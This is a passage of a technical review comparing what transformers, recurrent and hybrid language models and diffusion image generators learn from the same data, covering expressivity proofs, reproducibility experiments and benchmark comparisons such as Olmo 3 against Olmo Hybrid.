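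Some problems need both recall and state tracking. Suppose a program sets `bits = [0,1,0,1]` and `a,b,c = 3,1,2`, then runs `a,c = c,a` and asks for `bits[a]`. After the swap `a` is 2, and Python counts positions from zero, so the answer is 0. A model that missed the swap would look up position 3 and answer 1. Merrill and colleagues call this state-based recall. Their formal version has five pointers instead of three, and both the list of bits and the series of swaps can be arbitrarily long.

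They prove that a hybrid can solve it by switching layer type only once. If the recurrent layers come first, they apply the swaps to the pointers, and attention then fetches the bit. If attention comes first, it fetches all five bits, and the recurrent layers then apply the swaps to the bits. A transformer cannot solve the problem unless $\mathrm{TC}^0 = \mathrm{NC}^1$, because it cannot track the pointers. A purely recurrent model cannot solve it because a long enough list does not fit in its state, and this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

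The theorem assumes that the recurrent layers have negative eigenvalues, that the internal numbers have about $\log n$ bits, and that attention is idealised, with equal weight on the best-matching positions and none on the rest. It proves only that suitable weights exist, so Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks to see whether they could learn the tasks. The table gives the accuracy of each design's best run at the hardest setting. Guessing would score about 20% on state tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

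| Task | Transformer | Recurrent, with negative eigenvalues | Recurrent, without | Hybrid, with negative eigenvalues | Hybrid, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Recall from 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall, 128 bits and 128 swaps | 54% | 64% | 57% | 100% | 57% |

The results fit the theory closely, and the eigenvalues mattered as much as the mixing of layers. Both the transformer and a hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored close to chance on state-based recall. The transformer already did poorly with only four updates to track, scoring 51%.

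Hybrids have limits too. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers composing two functions, where a model looks up one value and uses it to look up another. A hybrid with just one attention layer needs resources that grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ to do this. The known lower bound for one attention layer without recurrence is higher, at $n \log n$, which suggests that recurrence helps, though nobody knows whether $\sqrt{n}$ is enough for a hybrid.

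### Learning a rule from examples in the prompt

Architectures can also differ in how well they perform a task they can all do. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied models that see a series of inputs with noisy outputs, infer the hidden linear rule, and predict the next output at every step. The researchers measured how much the models' total error exceeded that of an ideal statistician who uses all the evidence so far.

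In the simplest one-layer state-space and attention models, the weight on a past example can depend only on how long ago it appeared. The best state-space model gives older examples exponentially less weight, which achieves the lowest error possible under that restriction. The best attention layer gives equal weight to every example in its window and does somewhat worse. Attention is far better when the model has to find the relevant item by its content, and a state-space model needs exponentially more width to match it on such tasks. Arda and colleagues saw the same patterns when they trained Llama-type transformers and Mamba-2. The two kinds of model could therefore draw different conclusions from a prompt whose examples conflict, even if trained on the same data.

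### What reasoning, tools and hybrid layers remove

Models in use rarely have to copy, recall or track state in a single pass. A transformer can write out the value of every variable after each swap, so that it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last line it wrote, or it can run the program with a tool. A recurrent model can search the original document, and a hybrid can copy with its attention layers. These aids remove many of the limits, but written reasoning helps a transformer more than it helps a recurrent model.

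*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) works this out for one task. A model reads a binary string and then a position. It has to report the digit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. For the string 1011 and position 2, the digit is 0 and there are three ones, so the answer is 1.

A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can give the answer immediately. It doesn't need negative eigenvalues, because each digit is written twice in Steifer's prompts, which gives the recurrent layer two steps to record a flip. A pure attention model has to write out intermediate steps first, and the number of steps grows as a power of the input length. A pure Gated DeltaNet model whose state has clearly fewer bits than the string has digits fails however much it writes, because it has to compress the string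 before it can determine which digit it needs. Steifer assumes fixed-precision numbers, but the two negative results don't depend on an unproven conjecture.

Written reasoning can thus make up for a transformer's shortage of sequential steps, but it cannot recover details that a recurrent state has already lost, so a recurrent model has to read the text again to get them back. The limits on transformers still matter when a model must answer without reasoning first, as in a filter that immediately labels each message safe or unsafe.

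All these proofs concern answers that a model has to work out from its prompt. They don't apply to false beliefs picked up in training, since either architecture can store a short sentence in its weights.

Some differences between attention and recurrence persist in hybrid models, which use both. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, a piece of context and then erased either the attention layers' memory of it or the recurrent state. With only the attention memory left, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at retrieving exact items. With only the recurrent state, they retrieved nothing. When the context was an instruction to answer in a certain language, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, but about 1% with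 only the attention memory. In the latter case, a model told to answer only in French could still name French as the required language, but it replied in English.

With only the recurrent state, the models also tended to report words that were not in the input. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they accepted "sleep" as a word from the list. Erasing a memory puts a model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and the language came from the second.

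Li and Merrill found a related split between two trained 7-billion-parameter models. The hybrid was better at tracking which person had which attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. A hybrid could also fail in a way a transformer cannot, by losing an instruction from its recurrent state while its attention layers still hold the exact words. Afendulev and colleagues caused this failure by erasing the state, but how often it happens in ordinary use is unknown.

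## Image generators trained on the same pictures

Theory predicts that architectures will differ on copying and state tracking. Betker based his claim on a more open-ended task, image generation by large models. Diffusion models allow a clean test of this claim because a researcher can start two of them from the same random noise and compare their outputs picture by picture.

### The same noise in two models

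To train an image diffusion model, developers take a clean picture $x$, add random noise of strength $\sigma$ to get a noisy picture $y$, and have the network guess $x$ from $y$. The loss is the squared error of the guess, and exactly one function minimises its average:

$$D^*(y,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y].$$

The best answer is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to $y$, weighted by their probability given $y$. As with next-token prediction, it depends on the source of the data and not on the architecture.

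To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ step by step, each time moving the picture towards the network's current guess. A deterministic sampler follows the rule

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

and adds no randomness on the way, so the starting noise and the network together fix the final picture. Two networks that have learned the same function $D$ will turn the same noise into the same picture.

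Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, ran this test on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 noise images and compared the results with SSCD, a similarity measure designed to detect copied pictures. Their reproducibility score is the share of starting noises for which the two pictures are more than 0.6 similar:

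$$\mathrm{RP} = P\big(\mathrm{SSCD}(x_1, x_2) > 0.6\big).$$

The seven models in the main comparison included a transformer and several U-Nets (convolutional networks that shrink a picture in stages and then enlarge it again). They also differed in their losses, in how they added noise, and in their samplers, some of which produced a picture in a single step. The least similar pair scored 0.7, so the two models' pictures fell short of the similarity threshold on up to 30% of starting noises. Those pictures may still have looked alike, since a similarity of 0.4 already means a strong visual resemblance. In a wider comparison, models with similar architectures scored higher than the rest, but every pair scored above 0.6, so architecture had only a small effect.

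Other image generators failed the same test. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. Both turn a random vector into a picture, but two GANs given the same vector produced unrelated pictures, and so did two VAEs. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models do not capture the true distribution of the data.

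Two GANs could fail the same-noise test even if they had learned the same things from the data. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, point out that rotating a GAN's random vectors changes which vector gives which picture but leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. GAN training does not favour any one rotation. Diffusion training leaves no such freedom, so the difference between GANs and diffusion models on this test comes from the training objective and is little evidence about architecture.

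### Disjoint pictures and different pictures

With a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the function that minimises the training loss has an explicit form:

$$D^*(y,\sigma) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

As $\sigma$ falls, nearly all the weight moves to the training picture closest to $y$, so the sampler ends at that picture. A model that reached this minimum could therefore only reproduce pictures from its training set.

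Zhang and colleagues found that when a network was large relative to its training set, it came close to the formula, and different networks agreed because they were all copying the same pictures. They call this the memorisation regime. With more training pictures, the agreement dropped, then recovered in what they call the generalisation regime, where the networks produced new pictures and still agreed.

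Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) showed in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* that image generators can behave alike without sharing any training pictures. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, and trained two U-Nets on non-overlapping subsets of it. With up to 100 pictures per network, each network copied its own subset, so the two produced different faces from the same noise. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training pictures with some regions distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces did not resemble anything in either training set.

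From some starting noises, however, the two networks followed the same path only until about halfway and then split towards different faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same convergence with photographs of bedrooms and with a second convolutional architecture, but they compared only networks that shared an architecture.

Wang and colleagues varied both at once. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces, and all four models produced similar pictures from the same noise. Much of the similarity comes from very simple statistics. Suppose a network could use only the mean of the training pictures and their covariance (how each pair of pixels varies together). Along each main direction in which the pictures vary, the sampler would then keep the starting noise's relative position:

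$$\frac{x_0 - \mu}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \frac{x_T - \mu}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sigma_T^2}},$$

where $x_T$ is the noise, $x_0$ the finished picture, $\mu$ the mean, $\lambda$ the variance of the pictures in that direction and $\sigma_T$ the initial noise level. If one direction runs from dark backgrounds to light ones, and the noise happens to lie 1.5 standard deviations towards "light", the finished picture has a background 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* describes the same rule and notes that features of the final picture are already faintly present in the noise.

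Two random halves of a large set of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so a simple model that uses only these statistics gives almost the same picture for both. Real networks use more information than that, and they disagree more than the simple model predicts. Across starting noises, how close the networks came to the simple model's picture correlated only weakly (0.24) with how closely they agreed with each other.

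Wang and colleagues then divided the pictures so that the two sets differed systematically in their mean or variance. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. The sets were disjoint in both experiments, but only in the second were they different. Two sets of training data with no item in common can therefore produce nearly the same model if they come from the same kind of source. (Whether language models could be trained on text that is different in this stronger sense is a separate question.)

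Image generators may produce similar pictures even when their training pictures show different subjects. Zhang and colleagues found striking similarities between pictures from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and pictures from one trained on CIFAR-100, which has no images in common with CIFAR-10 and covers different categories of object. They report no score for this pair. Two collections of small photographs could well share broad properties such as colour and layout, which would make the models' pictures similar.

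### Where new pictures come from

If a perfect denoiser can only copy its training pictures, then a network makes new pictures only because it hasn't fully minimized its training loss. Two networks that make the same new picture must fall short of that minimum in the same way, and researchers disagree about whether the architecture or the data causes this.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue for the architecture, pointing to two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that the network's guess for a pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They derived the best possible denoiser under these constraints. For each pixel, it estimates which small patch of any training picture the surroundings came from, rather than which training picture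 the whole noisy image came from. Different parts of the image can then converge to patches from different pictures, producing a mosaic.

For example, suppose the training set has just two pictures, one all black and one all white. An unconstrained model would produce only those two. A model that computes each pixel from only its 3-by-3 neighbourhood can produce any of the exponentially many patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

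Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same noise and compared their outputs. On each of four datasets, the median $r^2$ (the share of variation that the formula accounts for) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the network that fit best. For a U-Net with attention layers, which can relate distant parts of a picture, the median fell to 0.77. The formula needs no training, but the researchers had to measure in the trained networks how the neighbourhood's size changes during generation.

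The theory also explains a well-known kind of error. Models trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, which don't appear in the training data, and the formula produced the same trousers from the same noise. Late in generation, each pixel depends on an area only about five pixels wide, so nothing in the computation limits the number of legs to two. Both convolutional designs made this error because they have this constraint in common. A network with attention might avoid it, since attention often turned the mosaic into a coherent object.

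Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the locality comes from the pictures. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not. The best linear denoiser relies on nearby pixels because they carry the most information, even though it has no built-in preference for them.

Two of Lukoianov and colleagues' findings support this. On CIFAR-10, trained networks relied on a simple local neighbourhood of pixels, but on centred portraits they also linked distant pixels that vary together, such as those of the two eyes. The researchers also added correlations between distant pixels to the training pictures, using edits too slight for people to notice, and the networks learned to rely on whatever pattern the edits contained. Because this experiment changed the data directly, it is good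 evidence that the data plays a causal role.

The architecture may still play a role. Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every face. This loses no information, so an ideal denoiser could undo the rearrangement, remove the noise and then reapply the rearrangement. But the network did much worse than on ordinary faces. It picked up some of the scattered structure, as Lukoianov's account would predict. Convolutional networks therefore seem able to learn non-local patterns when the data contain them, but considerably less accurately than local ones.

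### Small changes to a network trained on 1,000 faces

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reject both explanations as incomplete. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures from the same starting noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers (the layers that shrink the picture), produced fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers it mostly copied training pictures, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, the parallel feature maps in each layer, made the faces blurry. Another variant used circular padding, which treats the left edge of a picture as continuing from the right edge. It placed the parts of a face without regard to where they belong in the frame.

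Neither data statistics alone nor locality alone can explain these differences. Every variant was trained on the same data, and the standard version, the version with fewer channels and the one with circular padding all had the same receptive field (the area of the input that can affect one output pixel).

Network size may partly explain the pooling result. In the U-Nets that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used, going from three stages of shrinking to four raised the number of weights from 7.6 million to 31 million. If the same is true of Levine and Weiss's networks, the version that copied may simply have had more capacity to memorise. Levine and Weiss also present their results as sample pictures and don't give a measured rate of copying.

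They add a theorem about a denoiser that can only be linear. In one dimension, the best linear guess is

$$D(y,\sigma) = \mu + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the mean and variance of the data. This is also the ideal denoiser for a bell curve with that mean and variance. The sampler depends only on the denoiser, so it generates that bell curve whatever the data look like.

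If the data are the numbers −1 and +1 in equal proportions, their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. A linear denoiser generates a bell curve with the same mean and variance, so about two thirds of its outputs fall between −1 and +1, where there are no data. A network flexible enough to learn the ideal denoiser, $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, generates only −1 and +1. The two models' outputs will differ however many examples they are trained on.

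Levine and Weiss prove similar results for other restricted designs. A linear network with a bottleneck of $K$ numbers keeps only the $K$ directions in which the data vary most. A denoiser that computes polynomials of degree $d$ can use only the first $2d$ moments of the data (averages of products of up to $2d$ pixel values). A restricted network therefore ignores some information in its training data, and it learns the same thing from any two datasets that differ only in that information.

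### Whether more data makes architectures agree

The amount of data accounts for much of the conflict between these studies. Levine and Weiss used 1,000 pictures, which is close to the point where networks stop copying their training data. The U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 1,000 faces produced distorted near-copies, and Wang and colleagues saw mostly copying at 1,000 pictures and none at 3,000. That point depends on the size of the network and of the pictures. A small change to a network near that point can switch it from copying to producing something new. Even a U-Net and a transformer produce largely the same pictures when trained on 30,000, well beyond that point.

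More data does not always mean more agreement, though. Networks also agree when they have so few pictures that they all copy them, provided they have the same ones. And some differences persist when data are plentiful:

- A network that cannot represent the best denoiser stays different at any amount of data, as the linear case shows. The effect of padding may be of this kind. Kamb and Ganguli found that circular padding also made networks trained on MNIST, a much larger set of handwritten digits, produce textures more often than recognisable digits.
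- Kamb and Ganguli also trained two convolutional designs on the same faces. The U-Net could use the whole picture and produced better-structured faces than the other network, whose pixels could see at most a 17-by-17 area of a 32-by-32 picture.
- Fine detail converges late. Wang and colleagues found that going up to 30,000 pictures mostly reduced disagreement about broad features, while disagreement about finer ones stayed the same or grew.
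- Unusual inputs separate architectures. Zhang and colleagues had their CIFAR-10 models fill in a missing square in the middle of a picture. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two groups fell. Depending on the picture, the score across groups was above 0.5 or below 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the networks fill in missing squares differently. The method uses the derivative of a network's output, and derivatives may differ between architectures even when the outputs match. The method also gives the networks inputs that the training data do not cover, like the broken strings of letters in Reizinger's experiment.

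Levine and Weiss did not repeat their changes with a larger training set, which would be the most direct test. Based on the other results, I think that with more training data the version with four pooling layers would stop copying, while the versions that take in too little of the picture would still produce distorted images.

 The linear theorem supports the second half of that guess, since more data cannot give a network information that its design discards.

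### What carries over to language models

These studies support one of Betker's two examples. Convolutional networks and transformers produce much the same pictures when both learn by diffusion from enough of the same data. None of these experiments tested his other example, which compared diffusion models with generators that produce a picture piece by piece. Wang and colleagues note that their explanation applies less directly to autoregressive models, which make a chain of random choices, whereas a diffusion model follows a fixed path from its starting noise. Two language models with almost the same probabilities may still give different answers if they pick different words early on. Researchers therefore have to compare language models by their probabilities or by their answers to set questions.

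The result on disjoint data depends on two large samples having nearly the same statistics. This is true of text as well as pictures, so the result probably carries over to language models. If two developers collect separate sets of pages from the same web, that alone is unlikely to make their models differ much.

Language models in use may agree less than these image models do. Most of these experiments used small models that generated pictures without a prompt. A user's prompt is more like the picture with a missing square, because it supplies part of the input and may be unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, with one prompt and 1,000 starting noises. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 had the same training pictures and both continued from version 1.2, yet they scored only 0.63, even with the similarity threshold lowered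 to 0.4. Pairs among versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whose training subsets differed, scored below 0.21.

Small differences also matter more in text than in images. Two images can differ in many pixels and still show the same face, but a door code with one wrong digit will not open the door.

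## Language models of different architecture trained on the same text

Researchers usually compare language models by recording either the probabilities each model assigns to a fixed text or its score on a test. Several groups have done this with models that differ in architecture but were trained on the same or nearly the same text.

### Loss on one text against loss on another

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two models on each of three corpora, a Llama-type transformer with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with about 420 million. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational content, C4 is a more general collection of web pages, and The Pile mixes web text with books, papers and code. Including released models, they had over 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training.

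Each checkpoint gives one point on a graph. Its horizontal position is the model's loss on one body of text, such as held-out pages from FineWeb-Edu. Its vertical position is the loss on another, such as the correct answers to a set of science questions. Both losses fall during training, so the points trace a loss-to-loss curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a shifted power law fits these curves well:

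$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on the two texts, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the curve's slope and bend. With the made-up values $E_x = 2$, $E_y = 3$, $K = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, a model with a loss of 3 on the first text has a loss of 4.5 on the second. When its loss on the first text falls to 2.5, its loss on the second falls to 3.75.

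An architecture that learns faster moves further along the curve with the same amount of training, but it may follow the same curve as a slower one. If changing the architecture shifts the curve, two models that predict the first text equally well will differ in how well they predict the second.

Changing the corpus shifted the curve a lot for both architectures, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly. Swapping the transformer for Mamba hardly moved it, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The table shows the loss on correct answers, averaged over five tests, after about 8 billion tokens of training.

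| Training corpus | Mamba | Llama-type transformer |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The largest gap between the architectures is 0.16, while changing the corpus makes a difference of up to 0.87. Results on individual tests vary more than the averages. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on held-out pages from that corpus, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and the transformer's was 5.73. Among the models trained on The Pile, the transformer did slightly better on the same test.

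One group of released transformers did not fit the curve. These models used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that this caused the shift, though they did not test it. If so, sharing these weights had more effect than switching between attention and recurrence.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in transformers that place their normalisation layers differently. These layers keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range. Models of both designs with the same pretraining loss had similar accuracy on simple tests. But the two designs differ much less than a transformer and Mamba do.

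Lourie and colleagues also found that small models are harder to tune, which can distort any comparison between them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings brought a model within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A performance gap between two small models with different architectures may therefore mean only that one was badly tuned.

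Accuracy can change unevenly even when loss follows a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

### What an equal average can hide

Two models can have the same average loss and fail on different questions. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on the first of two questions and 10% on the second, and another model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.2 nats.

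The loss-to-loss curves also hold on questions that neither model can answer. Mamba never scored better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its loss on that test followed the power law just as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether matching curves mean the models behave alike.

Li and Merrill compared three 1-billion-parameter models trained on matched data: a transformer, a purely recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had roughly the same average loss because their different strengths roughly cancelled out. The recurrent model was better at predicting nouns, verbs and similar words that did not continue a repeated phrase. But when a token completed a run of five tokens that had already appeared in the text, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the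 other two models.

Models with the same average loss can also differ on long inputs. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared a transformer that uses full attention throughout with hybrids that replace some of it with cheaper layers. At 480 million parameters, the fitted loss curves nearly coincided at every amount of training data. But a measure that concentrates on words whose prediction depends on distant text showed large gaps when training data were scarce, which shrank with more training. In this case, more data made the architectures behave more alike, as Betker's claim would predict.

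*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares models' predictions for individual words. The researchers trained a transformer and two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, at 130 to 169 million parameters. They trained each architecture with six random seeds, and for a given seed they used the same text in the same order for all three. They then recorded the log-probability that each model gave to one word in each of about 78,000 sentences that were not in the training data. From the 80th training step on, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, both within and across architectures.

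A correlation of 0.93 is high, but much of it probably comes from regularities that any language model learns early. Michaelov and colleagues found that, after the first steps of training, three simple quantities account for at least half of the variation in a model's log-probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Two models that had learned only which words are common would therefore agree a good deal. The correlation also leaves about 14% of the variation unshared, and the models' mistakes could be concentrated there.

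This result does not favour data over architecture either, because transformers trained on a different corpus went through the same phases. They first matched the frequencies of single words, then those of increasingly long phrases. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the main cause of these phases.

### Eight billion parameters, with and without attention

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made the comparison at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a model made of Mamba-2 layers and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same training settings. An earlier round used 1.1 trillion tokens and included the original Mamba. Despite its age, the study is still useful because some of its models had no attention, and the hybrid had it in only 4 of its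 56 layers.

The table gives scores in percent after 3.5 trillion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Retrieving one item from among many similar ones | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |

The three models' average scores on the standard tests are within 3 points of each other, but their scores on the retrieval test differ by as much as 90 points.

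A single score on the exam questions can mislead, because the gap between the architectures depended on the test format. The standard format lists four answers, labelled A to D, and asks for a letter. In this format, after 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3%, Mamba 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Waleffe and colleagues also tested the models by showing only the question and measuring the probability of each answer's full text. Without worked examples, the scores in this format were 37.3% for the transformer, 38.3% for Mamba and 37.7% for Mamba-2.

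The three models had therefore learned about the same amount from the text, but the Mamba models had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. Waleffe and colleagues think attention makes that step easy. In the standard format, the transformer scored 18 percentage points higher than Mamba, so it was right and Mamba was wrong on at least 18% of the questions. Many of those differences came from the format of the test rather than from differences in knowledge.

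More training nearly closed this gap, but a gap remained on the phonebook test. In that test, the model is given a list of names and phone numbers and two example lookups, and must then give the number of another person on the list. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the longest input it had seen in training. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, both Mamba models began to fail on inputs of about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 still failed on inputs beyond about 1,000 tokens.

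A phone book of 1,000 tokens fits easily in Mamba-2's state, which holds about a million numbers per layer, so the model must have failed because of what it had learned to store. Its wrong answers support this, because they usually had several correct digits in the right places. Giving the name before the phone book helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. Putting the key first removed the problem in experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, but their small models had been trained specifically on lookups.

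Adding a small amount of attention solved the problem. The hybrid looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on long inputs did so beyond 150,000 tokens.

The hybrid and the transformer also failed in different ways. In one test, a model has to trace variables through a series of assignments after seeing one solved example. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 79.9%, while the transformer scored 0.35% because it tended to copy the answer from the example. The transformer did better at extracting keywords (53.5% against 36.5%) and at answering questions that require combining facts from two documents (48.2 against 41.9). Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents in the question-answering prompts disrupted the hybrid's recurrent state, since the question came only at the end.

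That last result depends on details of the test, though. When the irrelevant passages came from the question set itself rather than from random Wikipedia pages, the hybrid led by 38.5% to 35.0%. The hybrid was also more sensitive to prompt wording. On one set of questions, small format changes moved its score between 10.6 and 16.2, while the transformer's stayed between 15.3 and 17.7. Measuring the difference between these two architectures with a single prompt format could therefore give the wrong size or even the wrong direction.

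### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The best recent comparison is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 is a transformer in which three quarters of the attention layers use a sliding window, so they attend only to the previous few thousand tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, modified to allow negative eigenvalues, and keeps full attention in the rest.

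The match is close but not exact. Merrill and colleagues reduced the number of heads (parallel units within a layer) from 32 to 30 to keep the models similar in size, and slightly changed the training settings. They also used a slightly different data mixture and a larger batch size in mid-training, a later stage on selected, higher-quality text. The table gives scores before and after that stage.

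| Test area | Olmo 3, before | Olmo Hybrid, before | Olmo 3, after | Olmo Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After mid-training, the hybrid scores 0.8 to 3.6 points higher than the transformer in every area. Before mid-training, the transformer was ahead in code and general question answering, so architecture alone did not determine which model led in those two areas. Mid-training raised the transformer's maths score by 36.5 points, while the architectures differ by at most 3.7 points on maths. The choice of training text therefore affected overall ability much more than architecture did.

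Long inputs again produced larger differences. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tests, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at 4,000 tokens and Olmo Hybrid scored 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9. Merrill and colleagues had adapted both of these versions to long inputs by the same method. The released Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, but they had adapted it by a different method, so architecture accounts for only about 6 of the 14 points between the released models.

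Olmo Hybrid also learned faster than the transformer, Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its final loss was 2.14 nats against 2.17 for Olmo 3. This complicates the comparison, because a model that learns faster resembles one that has had more training. If that were the only difference, Olmo Hybrid should predict every kind of token at least as well as Olmo 3.

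### One token at a time

To test where the hybrid's lead comes from, Li and Merrill gave both models the same prose, code and markup. At each position $i$ they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A positive value means that the hybrid predicted better. In prose, the average was 0.0384 nats for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 nats for function words, such as "the" and "of". Since $e^{0.0384} \approx 1.039$, the hybrid typically gave the correct content word a probability about 3.9% higher in relative terms, for example about 20.8% where the transformer gave 20%. For function words, the probability was typically about 2.4% higher.

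The hybrid's lead also shrank when the next token continued a phrase that had already appeared, and was close to zero for long repeated phrases. Both models have attention, which can find the earlier occurrence directly.

Brackets showed a similar pattern. In natural text, the hybrid's lead was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, because a closing bracket matches an earlier one that attention can look up. Li and Merrill also wrote prompts that opened a bracket or markup tag, added filler text and required the matching close. On these prompts, the transformer had the lower loss at every distance they tested, from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

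Other prompts described two people with different attributes and later asked which person had a particular attribute. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance, while the transformer did worse than chance at intermediate distances, systematically favouring the wrong person.

More training alone would not easily explain why the transformer did better at closing brackets, so the two models seem to have learned somewhat different skills. The evidence is limited because Li and Merrill compared one model of each kind, with no second random seed as a baseline.

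Li and Merrill offer a partial explanation for the smaller gap on function words. If the type of word narrows the choice to $n$ candidates, any further information about the text can lower the expected loss by at most $\log n$. This limit is 0.69 nats for a choice between two pronouns and 9.2 nats for a choice among 10,000 nouns. Both limits are far above the measured gaps of a few hundredths of a nat, so they are consistent with the pattern but don't explain its size.

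The two models can disagree on individual tokens even when the average gap between them is small. Suppose the hybrid is ahead by 0.50 nats on half the tokens and behind by 0.42 on the other half. The average gap is 0.04 nats, but the hybrid gives the right token 1.65 times the transformer's probability in the first half and 0.66 times in the second. Finding out how often the models disagree would require the spread of $\Delta_i$ as well as its average.

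### Whether the same questions go wrong

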